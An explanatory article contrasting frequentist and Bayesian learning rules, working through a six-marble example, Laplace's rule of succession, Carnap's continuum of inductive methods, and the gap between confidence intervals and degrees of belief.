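# Frequentist and Bayesian learning rules: how they turn the same data into different beliefs

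## What is a learning rule, and how do frequentist and Bayesian rules differ?

A learning rule is a procedure that takes a data set and returns a belief about something unknown, such as the growth rate of an epidemic, the value of a house or the share of red marbles in a bag. A belief here is a probability distribution, which spreads a total probability of 1 over the values the unknown could have. Someone sure of one value puts all the probability on it, while someone less sure spreads the probability over more values.

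Learning rules come from two main families of statistical methods, frequentist and Bayesian. Frequentist methods, often called classical, developed in the first half of the twentieth century, largely through the work of Ronald Fisher, Jerzy Neyman, Egon Pearson and Abraham Wald. A frequentist judges a procedure by how often it would go wrong over many repeated samples. A Bayesian starts with a probability distribution over the unknown and revises it as data come in.

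The general definition of a learning rule comes from economic theory. *Games of Incomplete Information Played By Statisticians* (Liang, 2020) defines it as any map from data sets to probability distributions over the unknown. If Θ is the set of possible values of the unknown, a rule μ assigns a distribution μ(z) on Θ to every data set z, of any length. The only requirement is that the same data always produce the same belief. Bayesian updating is therefore a learning rule, and so are putting all the probability on the mean or median of the observations and ignoring the data to return one fixed belief. Liang's examples also include linear regressions that use different subsets of the available variables, and weighted averages of past cases that give more weight to those most like the new one. In an earlier paper, Liang called these maps "inference rules".

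An observer who wants to predict what people will believe or do usually cannot see which learning rule each person uses. People who apply different rules to the same data will disagree, so the observer has to consider every belief those rules might produce.

### Six marbles from a bag

Walley (1996) introduced an example that shows the differences well. A closed bag holds coloured marbles, but its contents are otherwise unknown. Someone shakes the bag, draws a marble, notes its colour and puts it back, and does this six times. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006), a set of lecture slides on Walley's method, gives the colours in order as blue, green, blue, blue, green, red.

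The unknown is θ (theta), the share of red marbles in the bag. Walley's own problem was to predict the colour of the next marble, but because each marble goes back into a well-shaken bag, the chance that the next one is red is also θ. For most purposes, blue and green can count together as "not red". Bernard calls such groupings partly arbitrary, and some Bayesian rules give a different answer when the grouping changes.

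One red marble in six draws is some evidence that red is not the main colour, but little evidence of anything else. What a person should believe about θ after these draws depends heavily on the learning rule.

### Two readings of probability

Frequentists and Bayesians use the same mathematics of probability but disagree about what a probability measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) explains that a probability can stand for something physical, such as how frequently an event occurs, or something epistemic, such as a person's degree of belief. Frequentists mostly rely on frequencies, and Bayesians mostly on degrees of belief.

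On the frequency reading, a coin has probability 1/2 of landing heads if half the tosses in a long series land heads. This definition works for draws from the bag, where red has probability θ because a share θ of an endless run of draws would be red. It does not work for statements about θ, because the bag's contents are fixed and there is no series of repetitions in which θ varies. Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, illustrated the point with the thousandth decimal of π, which he did not know but which was still a constant. He treated the average income of Londoners in 1935 in the same way. The probability that it lay between £100 and £300 was either 0 or 1, and the only way to learn which was to find out the average.

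A frequentist can give θ a probability if a random process produced the bag. If a factory makes one bag in ten half red and the other bags one-tenth red, then "the probability that this bag is half red" is a frequency among bags. Neyman accepted Bayesian calculation in such cases but thought the cases quite exceptional, because the unknowns that statisticians care about are usually constants, and when they do vary, nobody knows their distribution.

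On the belief reading, a probability measures how strongly a person believes something. One common way to define this precisely uses bets. Giving a claim probability 3/4 means being willing to pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. θ can therefore have a probability distribution, as can anything else a person is unsure of, such as the thousandth decimal of π. Critics object that a bet on a statistical hypothesis might never pay out, since no finite number of observations settles whether the hypothesis is true. This objection doesn't apply to the bag, because someone can open it and count. Bernard warns that the subject involves "probabilities about probabilities". The share θ is a long-run frequency, and a distribution over θ describes someone's uncertainty about that frequency.

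Neyman compared rival theories of probability, including his own, to Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry. He considered each theory sound on its own postulates and the choice between them a matter of taste, convenience and empirical fact.

### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Both schools use the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data, read as a function of the unknown. Each draw gives red with probability θ and some other colour with probability 1 − θ, so five non-red marbles followed by a red one have the likelihood

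L(θ) = (1 − θ)⁵ × θ.

The probability of the draws is about 0.059 if a tenth of the marbles are red and about 0.016 if half are, so the draws are nearly four times as probable in the first bag. The order of the colours makes no difference, since every sequence with one red in six gives the same product. The likelihood is not yet a belief about θ, because the area under its curve is 1/42 and a probability distribution needs an area of 1. A high point on the curve marks a value of θ that makes the data comparatively probable, but that value may itself be improbable.

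A Bayesian gets from likelihood to belief by adding a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantity that expresses what they believed before seeing the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each value by its likelihood, then rescales the products so they add up to 1. The result is the posterior, their belief after seeing the data.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a case that goes back to Fisher. A lady says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first, and she gets five cups out of five right. Suppose she is either guessing, with a 1/2 chance of being right on each cup, or has a real skill that gives her a 3/4 chance. Five correct answers then have probability 1/32 (about 0.03) if she is guessing and 243/1024 (about 0.24) if she has the skill. Someone who gave the skill a prior probability of 1/3 gets a posterior of 243/307,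 or about 0.79. Someone who thought the skill very rare and gave it a prior of 1/100 gets about 0.07. Both saw the same results, agreed on the likelihoods and applied Bayes' rule correctly. Under Liang's definition, they used different learning rules, because each combination of a prior and a model of how the data arise is a separate rule.

### Estimates, intervals and consistency

Frequentist methods need no prior. The simplest produce a point estimate, a single value computed from the sample as the best guess of the unknown. A standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the value with the highest likelihood. For the bag, this is the observed share of red, one in six.

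In 1937 Neyman observed that recent publications hardly ever gave an estimate without a plus-or-minus figure beside it. He concluded that statisticians wanted a pair of limits between which the true value presumably lay. He proposed the confidence interval, whose limits are computed from the sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, say 95%. That share is the method's coverage. The Bayesian counterpart is the credible interval, a range that holds, say, 95% of the posterior probability. The two can look identical in print, but the 95% in a credible interval is a degree of belief about this particular unknown rather than the coverage of a method.

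Statisticians also ask how a method behaves as data accumulate. An estimator is consistent if it converges on the true value as the sample grows without limit. If 30% of the marbles are red, the observed share in ten thousand draws will almost certainly fall within two percentage points of 30%. Similarly, a learning rule is consistent if its belief concentrates on the truth as the sample grows. A rule that returns "half the marbles are red" whatever the draws is not consistent. Consistency puts no limit on how far off a rule may be after only six draws, and two consistent rules can still differ widely at that point.

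### Why an estimate is not yet a belief

For a learning rule, a belief is a probability distribution over the unknown. A point estimate is a single number and a confidence interval is a pair of numbers, so neither is a belief in this sense. Neyman did not see this as a defect, because he did not think statistical methods were meant to produce beliefs.

Neyman's instructions for using a confidence interval are to observe the sample, compute the two limits, and state that the true value lies between them. With 99% coverage, a statistician who always follows these steps will be right in about 99% of cases in the long run, even if every case concerns a different problem. Neyman then considered a sample whose limits came out as 1 and 2. He denied that the true value has a 99% probability of lying between 1 and 2, because the true value is a constant and the 99% is how often the steps lead to a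 correct statement in the long run.

Neyman called this way of using data "inductive behavior", a term he had coined to help explain confidence intervals. He defended it in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science* (Neyman, 1957) by looking at how research ends. The scientist imagines some hypotheses, deduces what each implies for the data, and then decides what to do, which Neyman described as an act of will. One of his examples was Fisher's analysis of mouse-breeding experiments. Fisher found a result that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time, and concluded that the departures from the expected proportions were not due to chance. Neyman replied that this does not follow logically, since such results turn up about once in a hundred times when the hypothesis is true. In his view, Fisher had taken a calculated risk and chosen to act as if the departures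 were real.

If a statistical method is a rule for acting, we can assess it by working out how often it would lead to each action under each possible state of the world. Neyman gave the example of a rule for deciding on a vaccination campaign, which can be assessed by how often it would recommend mass use of a toxic vaccine and how often it would reject one that works. Each person can then choose the rule whose error rates suit them. Their beliefs may influence that choice, but Neyman thought it useless to regulate beliefs by formula. He also pointed out that people sometimes act against their beliefs, as he did when he bought insurance for pleasure flights that he was firmly convinced would not end in an accident. Twenty years later, in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, Neyman (1977) still described the task of mathematical statistics as deducing rules for adjusting actions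 to observations, and left the definition of success to whoever has to act.

In the 1957 paper, Neyman said that he objected to authors who invent a prior and impose it on everybody else, not to Bayes' rule itself. Not all frequentists share his indifference to belief. Fisher wanted his measures to guide a scientist's confidence in a hypothesis, and the philosopher Deborah Mayo and the econometrician Aris Spanos treat a method's error rates as a sign of how reliable an inference is. Fisher also proposed the fiducial argument as a way to derive a probability distribution over the unknown without a prior, but it works only for particular kinds of problem and remains controversial.

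So a person who wants a belief about θ must either start from a prior or add a step to the frequentist method. The simplest such step is to put probability 1 on the estimate. Economists sometimes model people this way. In *Statistical Inference in Games*, Salant and Cherry (2020) analyse games in which each player sees a small random sample of what others do, estimates their behaviour from it and chooses the best action given that estimate. But putting probability 1 on an estimate can make a person too certain. In the tea-tasting case, after five correct cups out of five, the maximum likelihood estimate of the lady's accuracy is 100%, yet hardly anyone would believe that she will never make a mistake.

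A more cautious person can hold any belief that puts all its probability inside the confidence interval. Liang applies this rule to two governors who have to judge from the same case counts how fast a disease is spreading. The rule doesn't specify how the probability is distributed within the interval, so it allows many beliefs, while the point estimate allows only one.

Starting from a prior avoids the conversion, because a posterior is already a probability distribution. The difficulty is choosing the prior, which is most awkward when, as with the bag, the person knows nothing about the contents beforehand. Walley proposed starting from a set of priors, updating each by Bayes' rule, and reporting the lowest and highest resulting probabilities. Before the first draw, the probability that the next marble is red can then be anything from 0 to 1, and the range narrows as the person draws marbles.

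## What does someone believe who simply adopts a point estimate?

For the bag of marbles, maximum likelihood takes a few lines of algebra. The likelihood of the six draws, (1 − θ)⁵ × θ, is zero if the bag holds no red marbles, since one came out, and zero again if it holds nothing else. In between it rises to a single peak. The logarithm of the likelihood peaks at the same place and is easier to work with:

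log L(θ) = 5 log(1 − θ) + log θ.

The slope of this curve is 1/θ − 5/(1 − θ), which is zero when 1 − θ = 5θ, so the peak is at θ = 1/6. The draws have a probability of about 0.067 if one marble in six is red, and less for any other share. With k red marbles in n draws, the same algebra gives k/n, so the maximum likelihood estimate of a share is always the observed frequency.

Someone who puts probability 1 on this estimate has a point-mass belief at 1/6. This belief gives a reasonable probability that the next marble will be red (1/6), but it gives every other share of red marbles probability zero. If a fifth of the marbles were red, the draws would have a probability of about 0.066, almost as high as if the share were 1/6, yet this person is certain that the share is not a fifth.

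The belief also does not depend on the sample size, so one red marble in six draws leads to the same belief as a thousand in six thousand. Bayes' rule cannot revise this belief, because the belief gives every other value probability zero, and a value with prior probability zero keeps probability zero whatever the data. After drawing a seventh marble, the person has to discard the old belief and compute a new estimate from all seven draws. If that marble is red, they move to 2/7, a value they had ruled out one draw earlier.

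### Certainty after one marble

The first marble from the bag was blue, so the observed frequency of blue was one in one, and someone who adopted that estimate would have been certain that every marble in the bag was blue. The second marble was green, which they would have thought impossible. None of the first five marbles was red, so before the sixth draw they would have given red a probability of zero and paid a full dollar for a ticket worth a dollar if the marble was not red. The sixth marble was red, and they would have lost the dollar.

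The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the use of the observed frequency as a probability the "straight rule", and he objected to it on these grounds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*, he thought certainty might be acceptable after a very large sample with no exceptions, but not after a small one. David Lewis (1971), in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, called the rule extremely unreasonable for the same reason.

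This is an objection to the belief, so a frequentist who uses estimates only to guide action, as Neyman did, can accept it and still use the estimate.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The best-known alternative is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made famous. After k red marbles in n draws, it gives the next marble a probability of

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

of being red. For the six draws this is 2/8, or 1/4. After the first blue marble it would have been 1/3, and just before the red one appeared it would have been 1/7. It never reaches 0 or 1.

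The rule comes from Bayesian updating with a uniform prior, which treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally probable. Multiplying by a flat prior doesn't change the shape of the likelihood curve, so the posterior is just the likelihood rescaled. The area under the curve was 1/42, which makes the posterior density 42θ(1 − θ)⁵. Its peak is still at 1/6. But the probability that the next marble is red is the average of θ over the whole posterior, and the curve stretches further to the right of its peak than to the left. The average works out as

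42 × ∫ θ²(1 − θ)⁵ dθ = 42 × 1/168 = 1/4,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Maximum likelihood and Laplace's rule therefore use the same curve, and differ in that one takes its peak and the other its mean.

Laplace's own example was the sunrise. He took recorded history to cover 1,826,213 days and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. This earned him much ridicule. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, points out that people often quote the calculation without Laplace's next remark, that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who knows what regulates the days and seasons. The rule is for someone who knows only the run of past cases.

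Even for that person, the uniform prior needs a defence. John Maynard Keynes thought the rule contradicted itself, because it starts by treating every value of the event's probability as equally likely and ends by giving the event a probability of 1/2 before any observations. This objection seems weak for the bag, because the uniform prior is about the share of red marbles, while the 1/2 is about a single draw. Someone with no idea of the share can consistently give the next marble an even chance of being red. The philosopher C. D. Broad also derived the formula in 1918 without using unknown probabilities. He considered an urn with a finite number of balls, drawn without replacement, and treated each possible composition as equally probable.

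A harder problem is that the answer depends on how someone sorts the colours. If blue, green and red count as three kinds, the rule becomes (k + 1)/(n + 3) and red gets 2/9 instead of 1/4, although the observed frequency is 1/6 either way.

Laplace's rule also goes wrong when every marble so far has been blue, but in the opposite direction from the straight rule. After one blue draw, someone using the straight rule is certain that the whole bag is blue. With a uniform prior, the probability that the first N marbles are all blue, given that the first n were, is (n + 1)/(N + 1), which shrinks towards zero as N grows. So however many blue marbles have been drawn, the claim that all future draws will be blue still has probability zero. Zabell explains that this follows from the prior, which spreads probability over a continuous range of proportions and so gives none to the single value "exactly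 100% blue".

Harold Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch pointed out in 1919 that a different prior avoids this. Suppose someone gives "all blue" a prior probability of 1/10 and spreads the other 9/10 evenly over the possible shares of blue marbles. After n blue marbles, their probability for "all blue" is (n + 1)/(n + 10), or about 0.18 after one marble and 0.92 after a hundred. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed another alternative to Laplace's rule, discussed in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023).

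### Carnap's continuum of inductive methods

In 1952 Carnap placed the straight rule and Laplace's rule in a single family, though the philosopher W. E. Johnson had found the same formula twenty years earlier. Lewis gives a simple way to think about it. Before computing the frequency, add some imaginary marbles to the sample, the same number of each kind. If λ (lambda) is the total number of imaginary marbles and there are two kinds, red and not red, the probability of red becomes

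(k + λ/2)/(n + λ).

This is a weighted average of the observed frequency k/n and the starting value 1/2, with weights in the ratio n to λ. The larger λ is, the more real marbles it takes to move someone away from 1/2.

| λ | Weight on the observed frequency after six draws | Probability of red after the first (blue) marble | Probability of red after all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight rule) | 100% | 0 | 0.17 |
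| 1 | 86% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 2 (Laplace's rule) | 75% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| infinite | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When λ is infinite, a person learns nothing from the draws. Anyone who treats every possible sequence of red and non-red draws as equally probable is following this rule, though the assumption sounds like a fair description of ignorance. It makes each draw independent of the ones before, so the probability of another red marble is still 1/2 after a thousand red ones. Carnap rejected the rule because it prevents learning from experience.

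Every λ between zero and infinity corresponds to a Bayesian rule. Its prior is a Beta distribution, a curve proportional to θ^(λ/2 − 1) × (1 − θ)^(λ/2 − 1). The number in the table is the mean of the resulting posterior, which spreads its probability over many shares. Someone could put probability 1 on Laplace's 1/4, but that would be a different learning rule, with the same overconfidence as before.

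### Haldane's prior

The straight rule is an exception, because setting λ to 0 doesn't give a proper prior. The closest substitute is Haldane's prior, which is what the Beta curve becomes as λ shrinks towards 0. It is proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)], and statisticians call it improper because the area under it is infinite, so no rescaling can turn it into a probability distribution.

Bayes' rule can still give a sensible result. Multiplying Haldane's prior by the likelihood of the six draws cancels one factor of θ and one of (1 − θ), which leaves (1 − θ)⁴. The area under this curve is finite, so rescaling it gives the posterior density 5(1 − θ)⁴, whose mean is 1/6. Whenever the sample contains both kinds, the posterior mean is k/n. Salant and Cherry use this rule to model a player who starts in complete ignorance and relies only on the sample.

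The Haldane posterior differs from a point-mass belief at 1/6, even though both give the next marble the same chance of being red. The Haldane posterior gives a probability of 0.24 to the share being above a quarter and 0.03 to its being above a half, and it narrows as the sample grows. The two beliefs lead to different bets when a question involves more than one draw. The chance that the next two marbles are both red is 1/36 with the point mass but 1/21 with the Haldane posterior, because under the latter a first red marble would be evidence that the share is higher.

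This caution disappears when the sample contains only one colour. After a single blue marble, nothing cancels the factor that makes the area infinite, and in the limit all the probability moves to "every marble is blue", just as it does under maximum likelihood. Bernard calls Haldane's prior "too data-glued" for this reason. He also credits it with an advantage over the other standard priors, because its answer for red doesn't depend on how someone groups the other colours. Walley's set of priors was partly an attempt to keep this advantage without the overconfidence.

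Salant and Cherry note that no proper prior produces Haldane's posteriors. No proper prior can match their means either, which would require a posterior mean of k/n for every sample. If one did, the posterior mean of θ after one red marble would have to be 1. Since θ can't be larger than 1, the posterior would have to put all its probability on θ = 1. But a red marble only rules out θ = 0, so the prior can't have given any probability to the shares strictly between 0 and 1. The person must have been certain from the start that the marbles were either all red or none red. For this person, a sample with one red and one blue marble has probability zero, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Lewis found the same oddity in Carnap's formula, where setting λ to 0 means that someone with no evidence must be certain that any two things are of the same kind.

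### Which estimate is closer to the truth?

A bad belief can still contain a good guess, so it's worth asking how close k/n and Laplace's (k + 1)/(n + 2) usually come to the true share. The standard measure is mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth over repeated samples. For the observed frequency it is

θ(1 − θ)/n,

and for Laplace's rule it is

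[nθ(1 − θ) + (1 − 2θ)²]/(n + 2)².

The first formula measures only how much the estimate varies from sample to sample, because the observed frequency is right on average. Laplace's estimates vary less because the two imaginary marbles pull them toward 1/2. This pull also introduces a systematic error, which adds the (1 − 2θ)² term.

With six draws and half the marbles red, the error is 0.042 for the observed frequency and 0.023 for Laplace's rule. Taking square roots gives a typical miss of about 20 percentage points for the first and 15 for the second. If only 5% of the marbles are red, the observed frequency has the smaller error, 0.008 against 0.017, because Laplace's rule pulls estimates towards 1/2 and the true share is near zero. Setting the two error formulas equal shows that, at this sample size, Laplace's rule is more accurate when the share of red is between about 13% and 87%, and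 less accurate outside that range.

That range covers most of the possible shares, and Laplace's rule also has the lower average error, 0.021 against 0.028, if all shares are equally probable. But that assumption is the same prior from which Laplace's rule is derived. Someone who studies rare diseases or manufacturing defects, where most shares are close to zero, has good reason to give those shares more weight.

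Carnap used mean squared error to compare his whole family of methods. For two kinds, his formula comes to

[nθ(1 − θ) + (λ²/4)(1 − 2θ)²]/(n + λ)²,

and the λ that minimises it is 4θ(1 − θ)/(1 − 2θ)², whatever the size of the sample. The best λ is 3 if a quarter of the marbles are red and about 0.2 if 5% are. It is exactly 0, the straight rule, only if the marbles are all red or all not red. The trouble is that nobody can compute the best λ without knowing θ. Carnap concluded, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* recounts, that no inductive method is inferior to another in every conceivable world, and at that stage he compared choosing one to choosing a saw or a car.

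Lewis looked for a way to narrow the choice without knowing θ. An inductive method can estimate the accuracy of inductive methods, including its own, and he argued that it makes no sense to trust one that estimates a rival to be more accurate than itself. Within Carnap's family, exactly one λ passes this test for any given sample. But when the sample is empty or all of one kind, that value is λ = 0, which in these cases produces certainty on almost no evidence. Lewis took this as a reason to reconsider the assumptions behind the result, including the use of mean squared error.

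### Many frequentist estimates

With marbles there is one obvious frequentist estimate, but with richer data there are many. Suppose several people use the same five invented sales to predict the price of a house that is 80 square metres and ten years old.

| Floor area (m²) | Age (years) | Price (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 200 |
| 80 | 30 | 220 |
| 100 | 50 | 240 |
| 120 | 20 | 280 |
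| 140 | 10 | 460 |

The mean price is 280 and the median is 240. They differ because one expensive house raises the mean but barely affects the median. To choose between them by maximum likelihood, the analyst first has to choose a model of how prices scatter around their centre. The estimate is the mean if the model is a normal bell curve, and the median if it is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

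Neither of these estimates uses what is known about the house. A regression can use it by fitting a straight line to past sales. A regression of price on floor area predicts 222 because the house is fairly small, while one on age predicts 384 because the house is new. A regression on both predicts 282. The line for floor area fits the five sales somewhat better than the line for age, but five sales are weak evidence for choosing between them.

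Another approach is to average past prices, giving more weight to the houses most like this one. Such averages are associated with the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, whose 2003 work Liang places among models of people as statisticians. The estimate again depends on a choice, here of what to count as similar. It is 247 if triple weight goes to houses within 20 square metres of this one's size, and 320 if it goes to those within ten years of its age.

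If each of these people puts probability 1 on their own estimate, each will be certain of a different answer. Checking whose estimate fits past data better will not always show who is right. In one of Liang's examples, a good has a high value if its attributes all fall within certain ranges, and people try to work out the ranges from past goods. Two people can choose different ranges that classify every past good correctly and still disagree about the next one.

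## What may one believe after computing a confidence interval?

Reporting a range of values avoids claiming certainty about a single one. The standard frequentist range is Neyman's confidence interval, and its 95% is easy to mistake for a degree of belief. Building the interval for the six marbles shows where the 95% comes from.

### Neyman's construction

Before anyone draws a marble, a statistician takes each possible share of red marbles and lists the numbers of red that would be unsurprising in six draws. For a 95% interval, the statistician usually starts with every number from zero to six, removes numbers from the low end for as long as their combined probability stays within 2.5%, then does the same from the high end.

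If half the marbles are red, six draws have a 1/64 chance (about 1.6%) of producing no red and the same chance of producing all red. The statistician strikes out both results. Striking out "one red" as well would raise the total probability removed at the low end to 7/64, or about 11%, so the list for this share runs from one to five. If 70% of the marbles are red, "no red" and "one red" have a combined probability of only 1.1%, so the statistician strikes out both and the list runs from two to six.

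After the draws, the confidence interval consists of every share whose list includes the number of red marbles that came up. One red is on the list for 50% and off the list for 70%, so the interval contains 50% but not 70%. Its lower limit is the share at which one or more reds would have a probability of exactly 2.5%, and its upper limit is the share at which one or fewer would:

1 − (1 − θ)⁶ = 0.025, which gives θ ≈ 0.004

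(1 − θ)⁶ + 6θ(1 − θ)⁵ = 0.025, which gives θ ≈ 0.64.

Statisticians call this the exact or Clopper–Pearson interval. Whatever the true share is, the number of reds is on that share's list in at least 95% of samples, and whenever it is, the interval contains the true share. The coverage is usually above 95% because the number of reds must be a whole number. It is 96.9% if half the marbles are red and 98.9% if 30% are.

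With a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.58, with 2.5% of the posterior probability on either side. This interval is similar to the confidence interval, but its 95% is a degree of belief after these six draws, not a coverage rate.

A 95% credible interval can fail to have 95% coverage, and a 95% confidence interval can have a posterior probability other than 95%. If fewer than 0.3% of the marbles are red, the credible interval never contains the true share, because even after six draws without a red marble it starts at about 0.36%. Its coverage is 95% only when averaged over bags whose red shares are uniformly distributed. A person with a uniform prior gives the Clopper–Pearson interval a probability of about 99% of containing the true share.

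### Why coverage is not a degree of belief

The gap between the two is small for the marbles but can be very large. Suppose two independent observations fall at random in an interval of length 1 centred on an unknown θ, so each lies within 0.5 of θ. Each is equally likely to fall below or above θ. Both fall below with probability 1/4 and both above with probability 1/4, so θ lies between them half the time. The range from the lower observation to the higher is therefore a 50% confidence interval, whatever θ is.

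Now suppose the observations are 0.6 apart. They can't both be on the same side of θ, because each side is only 0.5 long, so the interval certainly contains θ. If they are only 0.1 apart, it probably doesn't. When the distance r between them is less than 0.5, the lower observation is equally likely to be anywhere in a stretch of length 1 − r, and the interval contains θ only if that observation lies no more than r below θ. The chance of this is

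r/(1 − r),

which is 0.11 when r is 0.1 and 1/3 when r is 0.25.

A quarter of all samples have observations more than 0.5 apart, and in these the interval always contains the true value. In the other three quarters it does so a third of the time, which brings the overall rate to 50%. That rate is correct before the observations arrive, but it is no longer a sensible degree of belief once we can see how far apart they are.

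*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a submarine rescue. A ten-metre submarine has lost contact, two bubbles rise from random points along its length, and rescuers have one attempt to find the hatch in the middle. Several methods give valid 50% confidence intervals for the hatch's position. Under Neyman's theory, the best method is the one whose intervals include false positions least often. Among those compared, that method reports the range between the bubbles if they are less than five metres apart, and otherwise reports every hatch position consistent with the bubbles.

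This method can give the same interval for very different data. If the bubbles appear at 1 and 1.5 metres along a line, it gives the interval from 1 to 1.5, although the hatch could be anywhere in a stretch of 9.5 metres. If they appear at −3.5 and 6, it also gives 1 to 1.5, but now the hatch must be there. A rescuer who knows only the interval can't tell whether the hatch is almost certainly outside it or certainly inside.

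Morey and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to read the confidence level as the probability that an interval contains the truth, its width as a measure of precision, or the values inside it as the plausible ones. Similar problems arise in a method that psychologists use to estimate the share of variation in their data that comes from differences between groups. With three groups of ten people, one hypothetical result gives a 68% interval from 0 to 0.01, which looks extremely precise, but a tiny change in the data makes the interval empty.

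They advise reporting credible intervals and stating the prior. Neyman would have agreed with the diagnosis, since he denied that an interval supports any belief, but many researchers do base beliefs on intervals. A reply, *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals – A commentary*, largely supports the argument but raises the possibility that the distinction makes little practical difference. That seems fair for the marbles example and clearly wrong for the submarine one, so whether the distinction matters in practice depends on the method and the problem.

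### Relevant subsets

Fisher was already worried about samples like these in the 1950s. He called a group of samples a "recognizable subset" if anyone can identify it from the data and its success rate differs from the overall rate. In 1959 the statistician Robert Buehler made the idea precise with a betting game. *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits* (Cousins, 2011) retells the game with two players.

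Peter computes 95% confidence intervals and offers 19 to 1 odds that each contains the true value. Paula sees the same data, knows nothing else about the unknown, and decides each time whether to bet against him. A set of samples is a relevant subset if coverage within it differs from the stated level by at least some fixed amount, and in the same direction, for every possible true value. If Paula finds one where coverage is too low, she can bet only when such a sample occurs and win in the long run, whatever the true value. For the two uniform observations, the pairs less than 0.5 apart form such a subset, with coverage of 1/3 instead of 1/2.

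Cousins applies this to physics experiments that measure a quantity that can't be negative, such as the mass of a particle. Random error can still make the measurement negative. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, a standard 95% upper limit is the measurement plus 1.64. For a measurement of −2, the limit is −0.36, which is below every possible value. Paula wins every time she bets against such a limit. She also profits if she bets whenever the measurement is below zero, since she then wins at least 10% of the time and needs only 5% to break even.

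Some recognizable subsets fail Buehler's stricter test. *Coverage Is Not Ordering* (2026), which studies measurements that disagree, finds that the samples with the greatest disagreement don't form a relevant subset across the whole range of the unknown. A less obvious set, combining samples with extremely small and very large disagreement, can meet the condition for low coverage, at least in an approximate analysis.

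### Frequentist replies

Fisher's solution was to calculate coverage only among samples like the one observed. In the two-observation problem, the distance r has the same distribution whatever θ is, so it says nothing about where θ lies. It does say how informative the sample is. Statisticians call such a feature ancillary. Among samples with the same r, the midpoint of the two observations is equally likely to be anywhere within (1 − r)/2 of θ, so the interval

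midpoint ± (1 − r)/4

contains θ half the time for every r. It has a width of 0.45 when the observations are 0.1 apart and 0.05 when they are 0.9 apart. A Bayesian with a flat prior over θ would report the same interval.

This repair is worse by Neyman's standard, since other 50% intervals exclude false values more often. An example from the statistician David Cox shows where the conflict comes from. *Credibility of Confidence Sets in Nonstandard Econometric Problems* (Müller and Norets, 2016) works through it with numbers. A coin toss decides whether a measurement comes from a good instrument, whose error has a standard deviation of 1, or a bad one, whose error has a standard deviation of 5. The natural 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations each way for whichever instrument was used. An interval that extends 2.58 standard deviations for the good instrument and 1.70 for the bad one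 also has 95% coverage, and it is shorter on average. Its coverage is about 99% with the good instrument, where extra standard deviations add less length, and about 91% with the bad one. Someone who knows that the bad instrument was used has little reason to care about the average over both instruments.

Another reply is to choose better intervals from the start. For quantities that can't be negative, Cousins recommends an interval he developed with the physicist Gary Feldman. It is built by comparing how well each possible value fits the measurement with how well the best-fitting possible value does, and it is never empty. But he knows of no general method that guarantees good coverage in every recognizable subset, so this approach works case by case.

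Müller and Norets give a test for whether an interval can be defended as a bet. An inspector sees the data and the interval and may object that the true value lies outside it. For a 95% interval, the inspector wins 1 if the objection is correct and loses 1/19 if it is mistaken. The interval is "bet-proof" if no strategy gives the inspector a positive expected profit for every possible true value. The main result of this literature is that an interval is bet-proof if and only if there is a single prior whose 95% credible set, for some choice of that set, lies inside the interval for every data set.

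The range between two uniform observations fails this test, because the inspector can object whenever the observations are less than 0.5 apart and win two thirds of the bets at even odds. The Clopper–Pearson interval for six marbles passes, because a person with a uniform prior gives it a probability of more than 98% for each of the seven possible numbers of reds. Passing means that the data alone never give anyone a reliable way to profit from objecting. It doesn't make 95% the correct degree of belief, and a person with good reason to expect a mostly red bag could still reject the interval.

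Some intervals commonly used in economics do fail. Müller and Norets consider estimating a causal effect through other variables that are only weakly related to the supposed cause. In their example, a standard 95% interval is empty about 1.2% of the time and misleadingly short somewhat more often. To fix this, they choose a prior and then find the interval that is shortest on average among those that have the right coverage and contain that prior's credible set.

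### Two ways to turn intervals into beliefs

Even a bet-proof interval is only a pair of numbers. One way to get beliefs from it is to allow every probability distribution that puts all its probability inside the interval, as Liang does for the governors who study an epidemic. For the marbles, the interval runs from 0.004 to 0.64, so a person may be certain that 1% are red, be certain that 60% are, or spread their probability over the interval in any way. Their probability that the next marble is red can be any number in the same range.

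This rule doesn't specify how probability is spread inside the interval, but it allows none outside. A share of 65% therefore gets zero probability, even though the method can miss the true share in up to 5% of samples. A milder version requires only 95% of the probability to lie inside the interval and lets the rest go anywhere, so no share is ruled out. The probability that the next marble is red can then be as high as 0.66.

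The other way uses intervals of every confidence level at once. Suppose a scale has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram, and it shows 70 kilograms. The 50% interval runs from 69.3 to 70.7, and the 95% interval from 68.0 to 72.0. If someone gives each interval a probability equal to its confidence level, the only distribution that fits them all is a normal curve centred on 70 with a standard deviation of 1. Statisticians call this a confidence distribution.

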